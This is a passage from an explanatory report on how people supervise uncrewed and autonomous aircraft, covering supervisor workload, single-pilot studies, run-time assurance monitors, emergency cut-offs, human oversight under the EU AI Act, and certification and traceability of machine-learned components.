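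At the calculated maximum, the supervisor is busy every second, and the scheme works only if the aircraft need attention strictly in turn, which real aircraft do not. A standard queueing model gives the average wait if neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages (following exponential distributions) and there is no waiting within an interaction. With seven aircraft, each waits an average of 48 seconds for the supervisor, and with four, 16 seconds. In the cargo fleet's traffic encounter, the supervisor had only 17 seconds for the entire response.

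Average workload is a poor guide when one event affects every aircraft at once. Suppose a storm blocks the routes of all seven aircraft at the same moment, and each needs a new route within 90 seconds. At 30 seconds each, the supervisor can redirect three in time, and the last has to wait until 210 seconds have passed. With waiting included, only one of four aircraft gets its new route in time. In such an event, the number of aircraft the supervisor can handle is the deadline divided by the time per aircraft, however long the neglect time is. If such a storm comes once in 500 hours, it barely changes the average workload, so a staffing ratio based on averages will seem adequate until the storm happens. An airport closure or a fault in shared software has the same effect.

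One remedy is a command that acts on the whole fleet. Wing's pause command takes the same effort for 90 drones as for nine, though drones already in the air continue their deliveries. The supervisor's attention then becomes the weak point, because one unread weather report leaves every drone exposed to bad weather.

Fan-out also becomes meaningless when aircraft rarely need individual attention. Neglect time is then so long that the formula allows hundreds of aircraft, even though the supervisor still has to watch the weather and other traffic. Samantha Emerson, who leads a NASA-funded project on the subject at the research company Aptima, told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio involves more than the number of aircraft.

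Simulations that play through individual events can include queues and storms. *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* (Cummings and Mekdeci, 2013) presents one built to test whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. The cargo company would need to know this before assuming that its three supervisors can share twelve aircraft in a storm, because the supervisors would also have to agree on who takes which aircraft.

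### Other experiments with several aircraft

ASSURE (2021), a research alliance, noted in a report for the FAA that the standard US rule for small commercial drones forbids one person to operate several at once. Companies can apply for waivers from this rule. Much of the older evidence also assumes one aircraft per pilot. For example, NASA developed its first requirements for traffic displays and alerts on that assumption (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-UAS HITL*).

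In NASA's later Reaper experiment, pilots slowed down sharply mainly when two alerts came at once. Together with Wing's results, this suggests that simultaneous problems matter more than fleet size. However, the two experiments are hard to combine because the Reaper pilots had to steer each drone out of trouble themselves, while Wing's pilots mostly had to decide whether to pause.

Some of the most striking demonstrations provide less evidence than they seem to. Aerospace America reports that researchers at NASA's Langley centre flew five drones at once with one supervisor for each, then moved on to several aircraft per supervisor in simulations. At NASA's Ames centre, *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* examined an interface for people responsible for 100 small drones, with a central map and side panels listing aircraft and alerts. A task analysis can reveal that a screen is confusing,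 but it cannot show that someone would handle 100 drones safely.

NASA and the air taxi developer Wisk have tested a case closer to the cargo fleet. One person on the ground supervised three simulated aircraft on fixed routes in the San Francisco Bay Area and talked to air traffic controllers, who were also handling ordinary traffic. The researchers measured response times, task delays, situation awareness and workload, according to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*. The announcement gave no results for these measures, so the simulation is not yet evidence that one person can safely supervise three aircraft.

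### EASA's study of airliners with one pilot at the controls

*The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026), a review of research and policy, notes that large-scale operating data on air taxis and similar aircraft do not exist yet and that remotely supervised fleets resemble single-pilot operations. EASA has sponsored a detailed study of airliners with reduced crews. Manufacturers had proposed that one pilot could fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. The solo period would last up to two and a half hours.

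Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, tested the idea with five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning. After half an hour of cruise, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit and the captain flew alone. For three crews, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. For the other two, the solo period ended as planned, and the same problems began 37 minutes later.

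The researchers were looking for *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking. The woken crews dealt with the fire as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, and the captain had to complete the actions alone, with more effort. Judged by response time alone, that crew would have counted as a success. Three pilots are far too few to show how often this would happen.

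Captains reported more fatigue and boredom but less workload while alone than before or after, so the solo period would look like the easiest part of the flight on a workload scale.

Niedermeier and Buch ran a second set of trials over nine days in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. This time the captain left, and the co-pilot flew. In one scenario, a passenger became gradually more ill, with no obvious moment to call the captain back. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain returned two minutes after the call but then had to wait 15 minutes before helping, to simulate grogginess.

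*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) found that in the medical scenario, co-pilots who called for help early had less workload than those who waited. One co-pilot initially chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the captain came back. Most participants found it hard to follow the 15-minute rule, especially when the person sitting idle was in command. The captains had not really slept, and everyone knew the solo period would end early, so the co-pilots were probably more alert than they would be in the middle of a real night.

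Zon and Roelen then compared two-pilot and solo cruise flight in many scenarios, from smoke in the cockpit to a drift off course. In scenario after scenario, nobody was there to check the solo pilot's decisions. They concluded that a new system or procedure would have to do this checking for solo flight to be as safe as two-pilot flight. They could not estimate how well the planned support systems would work because the manufacturers had not given them details.

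EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that solo cruise flight is as safe as flying with two pilots. It listed five problem areas: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, the lack of cross-checks, and physical needs such as toilet breaks. The agency wants manufacturers to develop better cockpit technology and prove it with two pilots aboard first. For flights with a single pilot from start to finish, the project produced only a preliminary list of risks, in Roelen and van Droogenbroeck's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (2025).

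IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. The study does not support such a broad claim, because it assessed today's cockpits and could not examine the proposed new ones. It does put the burden of proof on the applicant, as regulators should want. A company that proposes one supervisor for several aircraft also removes the colleague who might have noticed the wrong diversion airport, and it should have to say who or what will do that checking instead.

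### The HAIKU method, applied to a control tower

Simulator trials come late in a project, when changes are expensive. HAIKU, a European research project, has developed a way to find human-factors problems earlier. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on an AI assistant for tower controllers at single-runway airports.

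The assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use the runway. For example, one aircraft is due to land, then a KLM flight is due to take off, then a British Airways flight is due to land. The British Airways aircraft approaches faster than expected. The assistant calculates that the gap is now too short for the take-off, moves the British Airways landing ahead of it and changes the numbers on the controller's electronic strips. The controller can ask for the reason.

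A human-factors specialist, the designer, an AI developer and a controller who has tried the system go through three steps together.

1. They answer 160 questions about the design, such as whether alerts get the user's attention without startling them. Unless a question is irrelevant or premature, an unsatisfactory answer leads to a design change.
2. They draw a diagram of what the human and the software each do, moment by moment, to see where the two could get out of step.
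3. They work through what could go wrong at each step with procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

In the third step, the team found that the controller continues to see the old sequence if the connection between the assistant and the screen fails, so the screen has to show whether the connection is working. The team also found that unannounced flying-school aircraft appear on the radar without an electronic strip, so the controller has to create one by hand and fit it into the sequence. If the order changes during a shift handover, the incoming controller has to understand it at once, so the team proposed adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist. The cargo fleet's supervisors would need something similar.

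Each analysis takes one to five days plus preparation, and a mock-up is enough to begin. However, the first step relies on the team's opinion, and the published answers show why this is risky. The team answered yes to the question of whether alerts get the controller's attention ("the alert is pretty clear"), but a few questions later they noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows that signal a changed sequence. They also marked the question about fatigue as not applicable because the assistant required no sustained performance, which is debatable for a tool that a controller might use throughout a shift. The method is good at finding problems to fix and test, but it has no pass mark, so a completed list of answers should not count as proof that controllers will notice what they need to.

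### Boredom and lost skill

Most experiments last an hour or two, but supervisors work much longer shifts. Wing's pilots rated their own workload as too low in every condition. In one group, the sensor estimate fell from 34 in the first quiet block to 25 in the third, within an hour, although part of the fall may be nerves wearing off. Airline pilots have trouble staying awake even with a colleague beside them. The European Cockpit Association surveyed some 7,200 pilots, and more than three-quarters reported "microsleeps", according to Daleo (2026), in *Survey*. The association represents pilots, so it has an interest in the subject, and the figure is self-reported, but it is high enough that a supervisor working alone at night should not be assumed to be awake.

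Neogi and colleagues trace designers' common claim that people are bad at monitoring to an old report by the psychologist Paul Fitts, which said only that people are poor *passive* monitors. If Fitts was right, the remedy is to give supervisors real tasks. An operator could require them to confirm each aircraft's fuel and the weather ahead every fifteen minutes, much as airline procedures require one pilot to check the other. The checks have to matter, or people will soon click through them. One manufacturer in the EASA project suggested that the cabin crew regularly check on a pilot flying alone, and a colleague in the control room could do the same for a supervisor. Shorter shifts are simpler, but each extra handover brings the problems the HAIKU team found.

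Lost skill is harder to notice because it does no harm until someone needs the skill. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of using automation, but they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. The job of a supervisor who has no joystick consists entirely of thinking. Casner's pilots had also once learned to fly by hand, whereas some future supervisors will never have done so. There is little direct evidence on how fast people forget how to supervise a fleet.

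Supervisors need to practise on failures they have not seen before, because practice with checklists would not be enough. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or set procedure covered the malfunction.

Flight coordinators could complete the five hours a year that Part 108 would require without ever having to intervene, and so get no practice at it. A better rule would require a minimum number of interventions, for example in response to several unannounced failures in a simulator every few months, including at least one that affects the whole fleet. The operator should run some of these tests near the end of a night shift and compare the results with those it submitted for approval. If supervisors who caught nine failures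 out of ten in their first month catch only six after a year, the original evidence no longer reflects their performance, and the operator should reduce the number of aircraft per person until their detection rate recovers.

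## Safeguards for when the person cannot act

A supervisor who is asleep, busy with another aircraft or cut off by a lost link cannot help, and training cannot eliminate such moments. An onboard system then has to act alone. Engineers cannot test the main flight software exhaustively, but they can use *run-time assurance*, in which that software flies the aircraft most of the time and a much simpler, trusted system takes over when it behaves incorrectly.

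### How run-time assurance works

The main guidance is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It uses the term *complex function* for whatever has not gone through aviation's accepted development processes, such as a neural network or a component from the car industry. Four trusted parts surround it:

1. The *input manager* rejects impossible data and checks measurements against each other.
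2. The *safety monitor* continuously compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the complex function's commands, with set limits.
3. The *switch* makes sure that exactly one source of commands reaches the aircraft.
4. One or more *recovery functions* serve as fallbacks, for example by climbing or landing.

Suppose the route planner on one of the cargo aeroplanes steers it towards a ridge. The input manager confirms the height from two different sensors. The monitor calculates that a standard climb will soon be too late to clear the ridge, so it selects the climb. The switch disconnects the planner and connects the climb function. Once the aeroplane is clear, the monitor can return control to the planner.

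The planner can then have a low development assurance level, while the four trusted parts need the level required for the hazard. ASTM also expects that manufacturers can improve the complex function after approval with fewer certification changes, but warns them not to use the architecture to make up for a badly designed one.

### The switching rule

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the aircraft inside the safe set. The safe set contains all acceptable states, where a state includes position, height and speed. An aeroplane diving steeply 50 metres above the ground is still inside the safe set, but no fallback can keep it there.

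Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe from then on. Let $\delta$ be the time that the monitor and switch need to react, and $F_\delta(x)$ all the states that the complex function could reach within that time, starting from state $x$. The complex function may stay in control only while

$$F_\delta(x) \subseteq R.$$

Suppose a cargo aeroplane's engine has failed, and it is gliding towards a field that the learned detector has classified as clear. The fallback is another approved field three kilometres from the first. If the aeroplane glides ten metres forward for each metre of height it loses, it needs 300 metres of height to get there, and perhaps 100 more to turn. A five-second reaction time adds another 20 metres if the aeroplane sinks at four metres per second. The monitor therefore has to reject the first field before the aeroplane is below 420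 metres.

If an independent sensor can check the field only from 250 metres, the monitor will detect a mistake too late for any fallback. Run-time assurance is then useless for this task, so the company has to improve the sensor, approve fields that are closer together, or develop the detector to the higher level.

ASTM has a formula for finding such gaps. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of states that fallback $i$ can handle, and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which monitor $j$ can detect trouble, the system covers

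$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

Designers must calculate this coverage and ensure that the system is used only within it. If the engine stops, for example, the coverage no longer includes the climb that saved the aeroplane from the ridge.

### Switching too late or too often

ASTM separates the hard limits, which the aircraft must never cross, from a *trigger threshold* inside them. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose and start a fallback, switch to it and complete the recovery. The calculation resembles the one for the intervention margin, except that a machine responds instead of a person.

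The monitor switches at a set height, the buffer, above its estimate of the last recoverable height. A larger buffer makes late switching rarer but causes more needless switching. The number of needless switches also depends on how close normal flights come to the ground. The invented figures below assume that the error in the monitor's estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 metres.

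| Buffer | Real threats for which the monitor switches too late | Needless switches per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16% | 1 |
| 40 m | 2.3% | 4 |
| 60 m | 0.13% | 15 |
| 80 m | 0.003% | 50 |

The 80-metre buffer looks safest if pilots leave the system on. If 50 needless pull-ups per 1,000 flights annoy them so much that they turn it off on 5% of flights, it will miss about 5% of threats, more than twice as many as with the 40-metre buffer. Drones have no pilot aboard to turn the system off, but each needless manoeuvre can still put a drone where air traffic controllers do not expect it.

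ASTM advises designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching between the complex function and its fallback, but does not give a number for either. The 2017 edition added that repeated use of a fallback in one flight may mean the complex function is not working properly. An operator should therefore record every activation, including those that ended well.

### A person as the fallback

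ASTM allows a person to serve as the complex function or as a fallback. Applicants may find a human fallback attractive because they already employ a supervisor, but that person must meet the same requirements as any other fallback. A fallback must use only checked data, have its commands available when the monitor selects it, and keep the aircraft within the hard limits. It should also signal the monitor when it is unavailable, but a supervisor who has fallen asleep cannot do so.

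An appendix to the standard classifies the pilot as an "unassured function", because a licence does not fully account for the ways people can fail. An applicant who wants to use a person as the fallback has to fill that gap with evidence.

A human fallback also makes needless switching more common. With the response times in the earlier traffic example, a supervisor needs 48 seconds if only one response in 100 may be late, while an automatic fallback might need two seconds. To give the supervisor enough time, the monitor would have to hand over control 48 seconds before the last recoverable moment, and its predictions are much less certain that far ahead.

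In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, a study for NASA, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) worked through a design with a human fallback, using an imaginary electric air taxi based on a reference design from Uber. Its highly automated flight software had a low assurance level. The fallback was a simpler control mode, developed to a high assurance level, in which a highly trained pilot flew the aircraft. They considered this reasonable if pilots were familiar with the change of mode and the aircraft announced it properly.

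Peterson and colleagues also assumed that air taxi companies would later move to minimally trained pilots. That change would remove the fallback on which the safety argument depends, even if the software stayed the same. They saw the period with trained pilots as time for the software to mature, but service experience alone would not replace that fallback. An approval based on their design should state the pilot's required skills as a condition and lapse when the company stops meeting it.

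### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a run-time assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the complex function. Hobbs and Li (2023) point out in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system contains no machine learning.

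ASTM's appendix describes how systems of this type work. The monitor uses the aircraft's position, speed and bank angle to predict one or more escape paths, and compares them with a digital terrain map. When impact is imminent, the autopilot takes over. On the F-16, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot gets control back once the flight path is clear of the ground.

A simplified calculation shows how little time there is. If an aircraft flies at constant speed $V$ in a dive at angle $\gamma$ and pulls up with load factor $n$, it loses a height of

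$$h = \frac{V^2}{g}\ln\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

before it is level. At 200 metres per second, in a 30-degree dive with a 5 g pull, that is about 134 metres. If the roll takes 1.5 seconds first, the aircraft loses another 150, so the manoeuvre has to start at least 284 metres above the ground. Each second of delay costs a further 100 metres. The remote pilots in NASA's radar study took 8.5 seconds on average to respond to a traffic warning, which in this dive would cost 850 metres.

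The pilot can override an Auto GCAS manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick, and can also turn the system off. Designers therefore had to earn pilots' acceptance, and one pilot in an earlier study of trust thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers ranked their requirements "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions", with the system's main purpose last. The system acts only after a pilot would normally have acted, so it rarely disturbs a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

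Hobbs and Li report that by 2023 Auto GCAS had been credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. Both worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, but the figure is believable because the system triggers so late that few of those pilots were probably about to recover unaided. The count excludes needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so we cannot calculate a success rate from it.

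### When less control serves the pilot

When a pilot blacks out in a tight turn, Auto GCAS can take control for a few seconds to prevent a crash. This serves the pilot's own aims, because the pilot still wants to live but cannot act. More pilots would have died if they had needed to keep control themselves at every moment. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the aircraft tracks the pilot's reasons better with the system than without it.

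Software cannot know what a pilot intends, but this matters little for preventing ground collisions, because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground, the intervention lasts seconds, and the rare pilot with a good reason to continue can override it. The case for letting software act is much weaker when a drone has to choose between coming down on a road and on a roof, because people disagree about that choice and nobody can reverse it a few seconds later.

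A brief takeover by software does not always help either, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. A designer who put "do no harm" first would have compared the two angle-of-attack sensors before letting the software push the nose down. F3269 likewise requires the input manager to check all data for consistency.

### Remote and delegated oversight

Run-time assurance deals with specific hazards, such as terrain. EASA's Level 3 raises the broader question of who oversees software with full authority over a decision. In announcing Proposed Issue 03, EASA described operations in which the human may be "either remotely present, or not present". The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a form of oversight for each case.

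Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. The alert should come from an independent monitor, because software that has misinterpreted a situation may not detect its own mistake. The person also needs time to work out what is happening, because they were not following the flight.

Under *delegated oversight*, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. According to the essay, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. EASA has to incorporate the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

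An independent system does not get bored, but whether oversight delegated to it is still *human* oversight is debatable. Arguably it is, because people decide what the system watches for, set its limits and approve it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists built-in limits that a system cannot override as a possible measure for human oversight. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA software expert Guillaume Soudain said of an earlier version of the levels that none would "fully escape human oversight" because full oversight of the design phase is mandatory.

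The opposing argument rests on the text of Article 14, which lists what natural persons must be able to do, including interpret the system's output, override it and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on when human oversight is effective, concludes that the article requires a human who can override the system but does not require that human to be present. On that reading, delegated oversight is enough only if somebody keeps a working stop command, and losing the link would remove it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* also lists built-in limits alongside competent people and responsiveness to the operator, so it offers little support for replacing the people altogether.

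Pilots' associations object on principle. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority". Its joint paper with IFALPA, *Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation*, calls for humans to keep full control in all operations. Both statements concern AI, but the same principle applied to conventional software would be an argument against a system that pulls an aircraft out of a dive when its pilot is unconscious.

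The argument against counting the oversight system as human oversight is stronger for the flight itself, when nobody meets the conditions for adequate control. The assessor can test the earlier decision of whoever set the limits, such as the cargo company's chief engineer, just as they can test the decision of a planner who sets a drone's no-fly areas. The assessor should treat the oversight system as equipment, not as a supervisor.

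The value of oversight equipment depends on how independent it is of the system it checks. Two programs written by different teams are not independent if they rely on the same camera. Suppose the landing-site detector and the oversight system each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss one obstacle in a million. But if 5% of the detector's misses have causes that also blind the oversight system, such as low sun shining into a shared camera, both will miss about one in 20,000, or 50 times as many.

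### When the emergency cut-off fails

When an aircraft stops responding, the last fallback is to end the flight by cutting the motors. On 4 July 2019, Alauda demonstrated its Airspeeder Mk II, an uncrewed 95-kilogram scale model of a flying racing vehicle, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that the remote pilot lost control and operated the "kill switch", which had no effect.

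The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace at a point where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran out, it fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its permitted area. Nobody was hurt. The investigators found that Alauda had not designed, built or tested the aircraft to any recognisable standard. The Civil Aviation Authority had allowed the flight on the basis of the operator's safety case, without inspecting the aircraft. The investigators made 15 safety recommendations.

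The remote pilot noticed the problem, had the authority to end the flight and acted, but had no effective means of stopping the aircraft. An allocation table would have listed the kill switch as a means of control, and the design would have passed.

The switching rule applies even to a working motor cut-off. The pilot must use it while the aircraft will still land where nobody is, because the aircraft keeps moving forward as it falls. Without air resistance or wind, an aircraft at height $h$ and horizontal speed $v$ travels a further $v\sqrt{2h/g}$. At 100 metres and 20 metres per second, that is about 90 metres. If the pilot needs three seconds to react, the aircraft covers another 60 metres, so the decision point has to be at least 150 metres inside the edge of the cleared area.

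Designers also have to decide what happens if the cut-off's radio link fails. If the motors stop only on command, a failed link disables the cut-off. The alternative is to stop them whenever a steady "keep flying" signal disappears, but then even a brief dropout brings the aircraft down. The steady signal is the better choice for a test flight over an empty field, but an air taxi carrying passengers needs a fallback that lands it.

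Finally, a cut-off can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on a normal flight. If it fails at a rate $\lambda$ per hour and someone checks it every $T$ hours, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly $\lambda T/2$. At one failure per 10,000 hours, a check every 1,000 hours leaves a 5% chance, while a check before each one-hour flight leaves 0.005%. The 2017 edition of ASTM F3269 required a start-up check that every component was working. The 2021 edition more generally requires designers to ensure that failures of the trusted parts are detected and handled. The operator should test a cut-off before each flight by using it to stop running motors on the ground, with the same transmitter and radio path that the pilot would use in an emergency.

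## Tracing behaviour back to requirements, data and design

A monitor on one of the cargo aeroplanes may reject a landing field that the learned detector had called clear. That prevents an accident, but it doesn't explain why the detector was wrong or whether it will make the same mistake over other fields. In conventional software, engineers look for the cause by following documented links from the behaviour to the code and from the code to its requirement. A trained model has no such links inside it, so its developers have to document other things.

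### Following a requirement in both directions

Two standards guide most of this work. ARP4754B, which SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) supplements with non-binding advice, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. DO-178C covers their software. Suppose the cargo aeroplanes have conventional software that warns the supervisor about low fuel. Its chain might look like this:

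1. **Aircraft function:** manage the fuel.
2. **System requirement:** alert the supervisor when less than 45 minutes of fuel remains.
3. **Software requirement:** every second, divide the fuel on board by the current rate of consumption.
4. **Code:** the lines that read the two sensors and do the division.
5. **Test:** feed in known fuel quantities and check that the alert appears at 45 minutes.

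*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, for the most critical software, DO-178C splits the third step into high-level and low-level requirements and requires links in both directions across every layer.

Engineers trace forwards from requirements to code to find missing functions. If the system requirements call for an alert when a fuel sensor fails, but no code produces one, the trace from that requirement stops early. Engineers trace backwards from code to requirements to find unintended functions. For example, a programmer may have left in a routine that silences alerts during maintenance. No requirement calls for that routine, so it is extraneous code and counts against the applicant even if it works perfectly. This is sensible, because nobody has asked what would happen if the routine ran in flight.

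Some requirements legitimately have no parent requirement. For example, fuel sloshes in the tank, so the engineers may decide to average the reading over 30 seconds. No higher-level requirement specifies this, and it delays the alert. Engineers call such a choice a *derived requirement* and pass it to the safety assessors, who may object to the delay.

### Where the chain breaks

Engineers can test a learned detector against an ordinary requirement such as "Report the site as blocked if a vehicle is on it". A programmer would write particular lines of code to meet that requirement, whereas a training algorithm adjusts millions of weights together to reduce errors on example images. No single weight recognises vehicles, so engineers cannot trace the requirement to one weight or point to the one that makes the detector overlook a van. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025),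 a presentation by two bodies that write aviation standards, describes low-level design of this kind as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

Both checks therefore fail, because the requirement traces forward to all the weights at once, and any given weight may trace back to every requirement or to none. The model may have learned to respond to something that no requirement specifies, and there are no separate lines of code that would reveal this.

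Zietsman attributes the break in traceability partly to randomness, since some AI systems give different outputs for the same input. That is true of language models that sample their words, but a landing detector with frozen weights will normally give the same answer every time it receives the same image. Engineers can reproduce a mistake and still not know which requirement the responsible weights serve.

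Learned functions are easier to check when the correct outputs are already known. The collision avoidance system ACAS X relies on precalculated advice that takes up too much memory to store easily on certified hardware, so researchers have compressed it with neural networks. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that a network alone loses some of the data, and that a hybrid design called a Safety Net can keep the compressed data correct. Engineers can check the network against the original data, which give the right answer for every stored case. They can't do the same for a network that interprets photographs of a field, because nobody has a right answer for every possible photograph.

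### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's substitute is *learning assurance*, which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model copes with inputs it has not seen before. EASA set out the details in Issue 02 of its concept paper, and Proposed Issue 03 keeps the approach. EASA draws the process as a W, with one V for data and training followed by another for implementation. For the cargo company's detector, the steps would be roughly these:

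1. Engineers write the requirements for the learned component, including the conditions it must handle and the quality of its data.
2. They collect and label images, then divide them into separate sets for training, for comparing candidate models and for the final test.
3. They choose a type of model, set acceptable error levels and train it.
4. They test the trained model on the images reserved for the final test. This is the middle peak of the W.
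5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They test it again there, because conversion can change the results. A score that shifts from 0.501 to 0.499 could turn "blocked" into "clear".
7. They confirm that the data and tests covered the declared conditions, and that the complete component meets its requirements.

EASA uses the term "operational design domain" more narrowly than most. It calls the conditions for the whole system the *operational domain* and reserves *operational design domain* for a finer description that applies to the learned component. The operational domain might specify daylight, for example, and the operational design domain would add the brightness and contrast of the image and the blur from engine vibration. As well as tracing behaviours, developers trace these conditions by linking each parameter to its counterpart at system level, if it has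 one.

EASA does not say how to derive one domain from the other. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose five steps. Developers describe the users and operations, tabulate the system's operating conditions, divide the system into functions, derive the ranges and distributions that the learned component must handle, and then choose the model's inputs. Werner and colleagues applied these steps to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system, and obtained a more detailed design domain than others had defined for the same use. A more detailed domain is not necessarily complete, and they say that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives.

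Under Issue 02, developers should be able to trace each data set back to its source through every crop, correction and label, and to repeat each step. They also keep the data sets and the tools used to process them under version control. If an auditor discovers that a contractor labelled 300 flooded fields as dry, the company can list every model version trained on those images and every aircraft that carries one. It cannot tell which weights or past outputs the bad labels affected. To estimate the effect, it would have to train a new model without the bad labels and compare the two.

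Version control works only if the model stops changing. EASA does not yet accept models that keep learning in service, and Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), recommends fixed models for early applications.

For safety-related uses, EASA asks that the training and test sets have no data point in common. This isn't enough to separate them, because two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. The cargo company should instead keep whole airfields out of the training data and use them for testing. If engineers study the model's test errors and then correct the model, its next score on the same images will overstate its performance, and EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

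### What tests of generalisation and robustness can show

EASA wants applicants to put a number on how much worse a model might perform in service than in development. One approach comes from statistical learning theory. If $N$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures how flexible the type of model is (its *VC dimension*), then with probability $1-\delta$ the gap $G$ between the two error rates satisfies

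$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With a million training images, 95% confidence and a $d$ of 10,000, which is very low for a modern vision network, the formula allows a gap of 23 percentage points. A detector with a 1% error rate in training might have a rate of 24% in service, so the guarantee is useless for approval. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

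A bound from the test set is much tighter because it does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula puts the true error rate at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, at the same confidence. But as with the supervisors' late responses, showing that an error rate is very small takes a very large test. Showing fewer than one error in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent images without a mistake. These figures also assume that the test images resemble those the aircraft will encounter.

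To check that resemblance, developers can divide the design domain into cells and count the images in each. Ten parameters with five ranges each make almost 9.8 million cells, so Issue 02 expects tests to cover all pairs of parameters instead, which takes only 1,125 combinations. A detector could pass all these tests and still fail when three conditions occur together, such as low sun, wet grass and a dusty lens.

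Developers also test *stability*, by adding small disturbances such as sensor noise, and *robustness*, by using fog, snow, images from outside the design domain and inputs designed to fool the model. In a few cases they can replace tests with proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts how *Reluplex*, a program for verifying neural networks, proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. Such a proof is better than a trace link because it shows that the network meets a requirement for every input in a stated region. But it works only for small networks, and only when engineers can write the requirement in terms of the inputs. They can do that for the distance and speed of another aircraft, but not for "a van on a field", which nobody can define as a set of pixel values.

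### The design domain as a stand-in for traceability

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 calls the operational domain and the design domain together a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot identify the rule that produced an output can at least say that it occurred under conditions the developers had designed and tested the system for.

This is worth having. The declared conditions give developers a checklist for their data, and an assessor can look for gaps in it, such as a lack of images with the sun below ten degrees. They also help to divide responsibility. If the cargo company flew in fog that the manufacturer had excluded, the company has to explain why. If the conditions were within the declared limits, the manufacturer does. (Establishing which it was depends on monitoring the conditions in flight.)

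A design domain specifies where a system should operate but, unlike a requirement, not what it should do there. Two detectors could have the same domain and the same test score even though one recognises vehicles and the other recognises the tyre tracks behind them. An assessor could not use the domain to tell them apart.

No one can specify the domain completely, either. EASA notes that it is impossible to codify every background that might appear in an image. A field next to a new solar farm could be within every declared range of light, weather and height and still look unlike anything in the training data.

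The design domain is therefore a reasonable substitute for tracing forwards, because developers can use it to see what they have not yet covered. It does not replace tracing backwards well, because it has no equivalent of the search for extraneous code, which is how engineers find behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Looking inside a runway finder

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to recover part of the backward link for a landing function. They trained a network to find four reference points on a runway, from which other software can calculate the aircraft's position. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can make the calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres.

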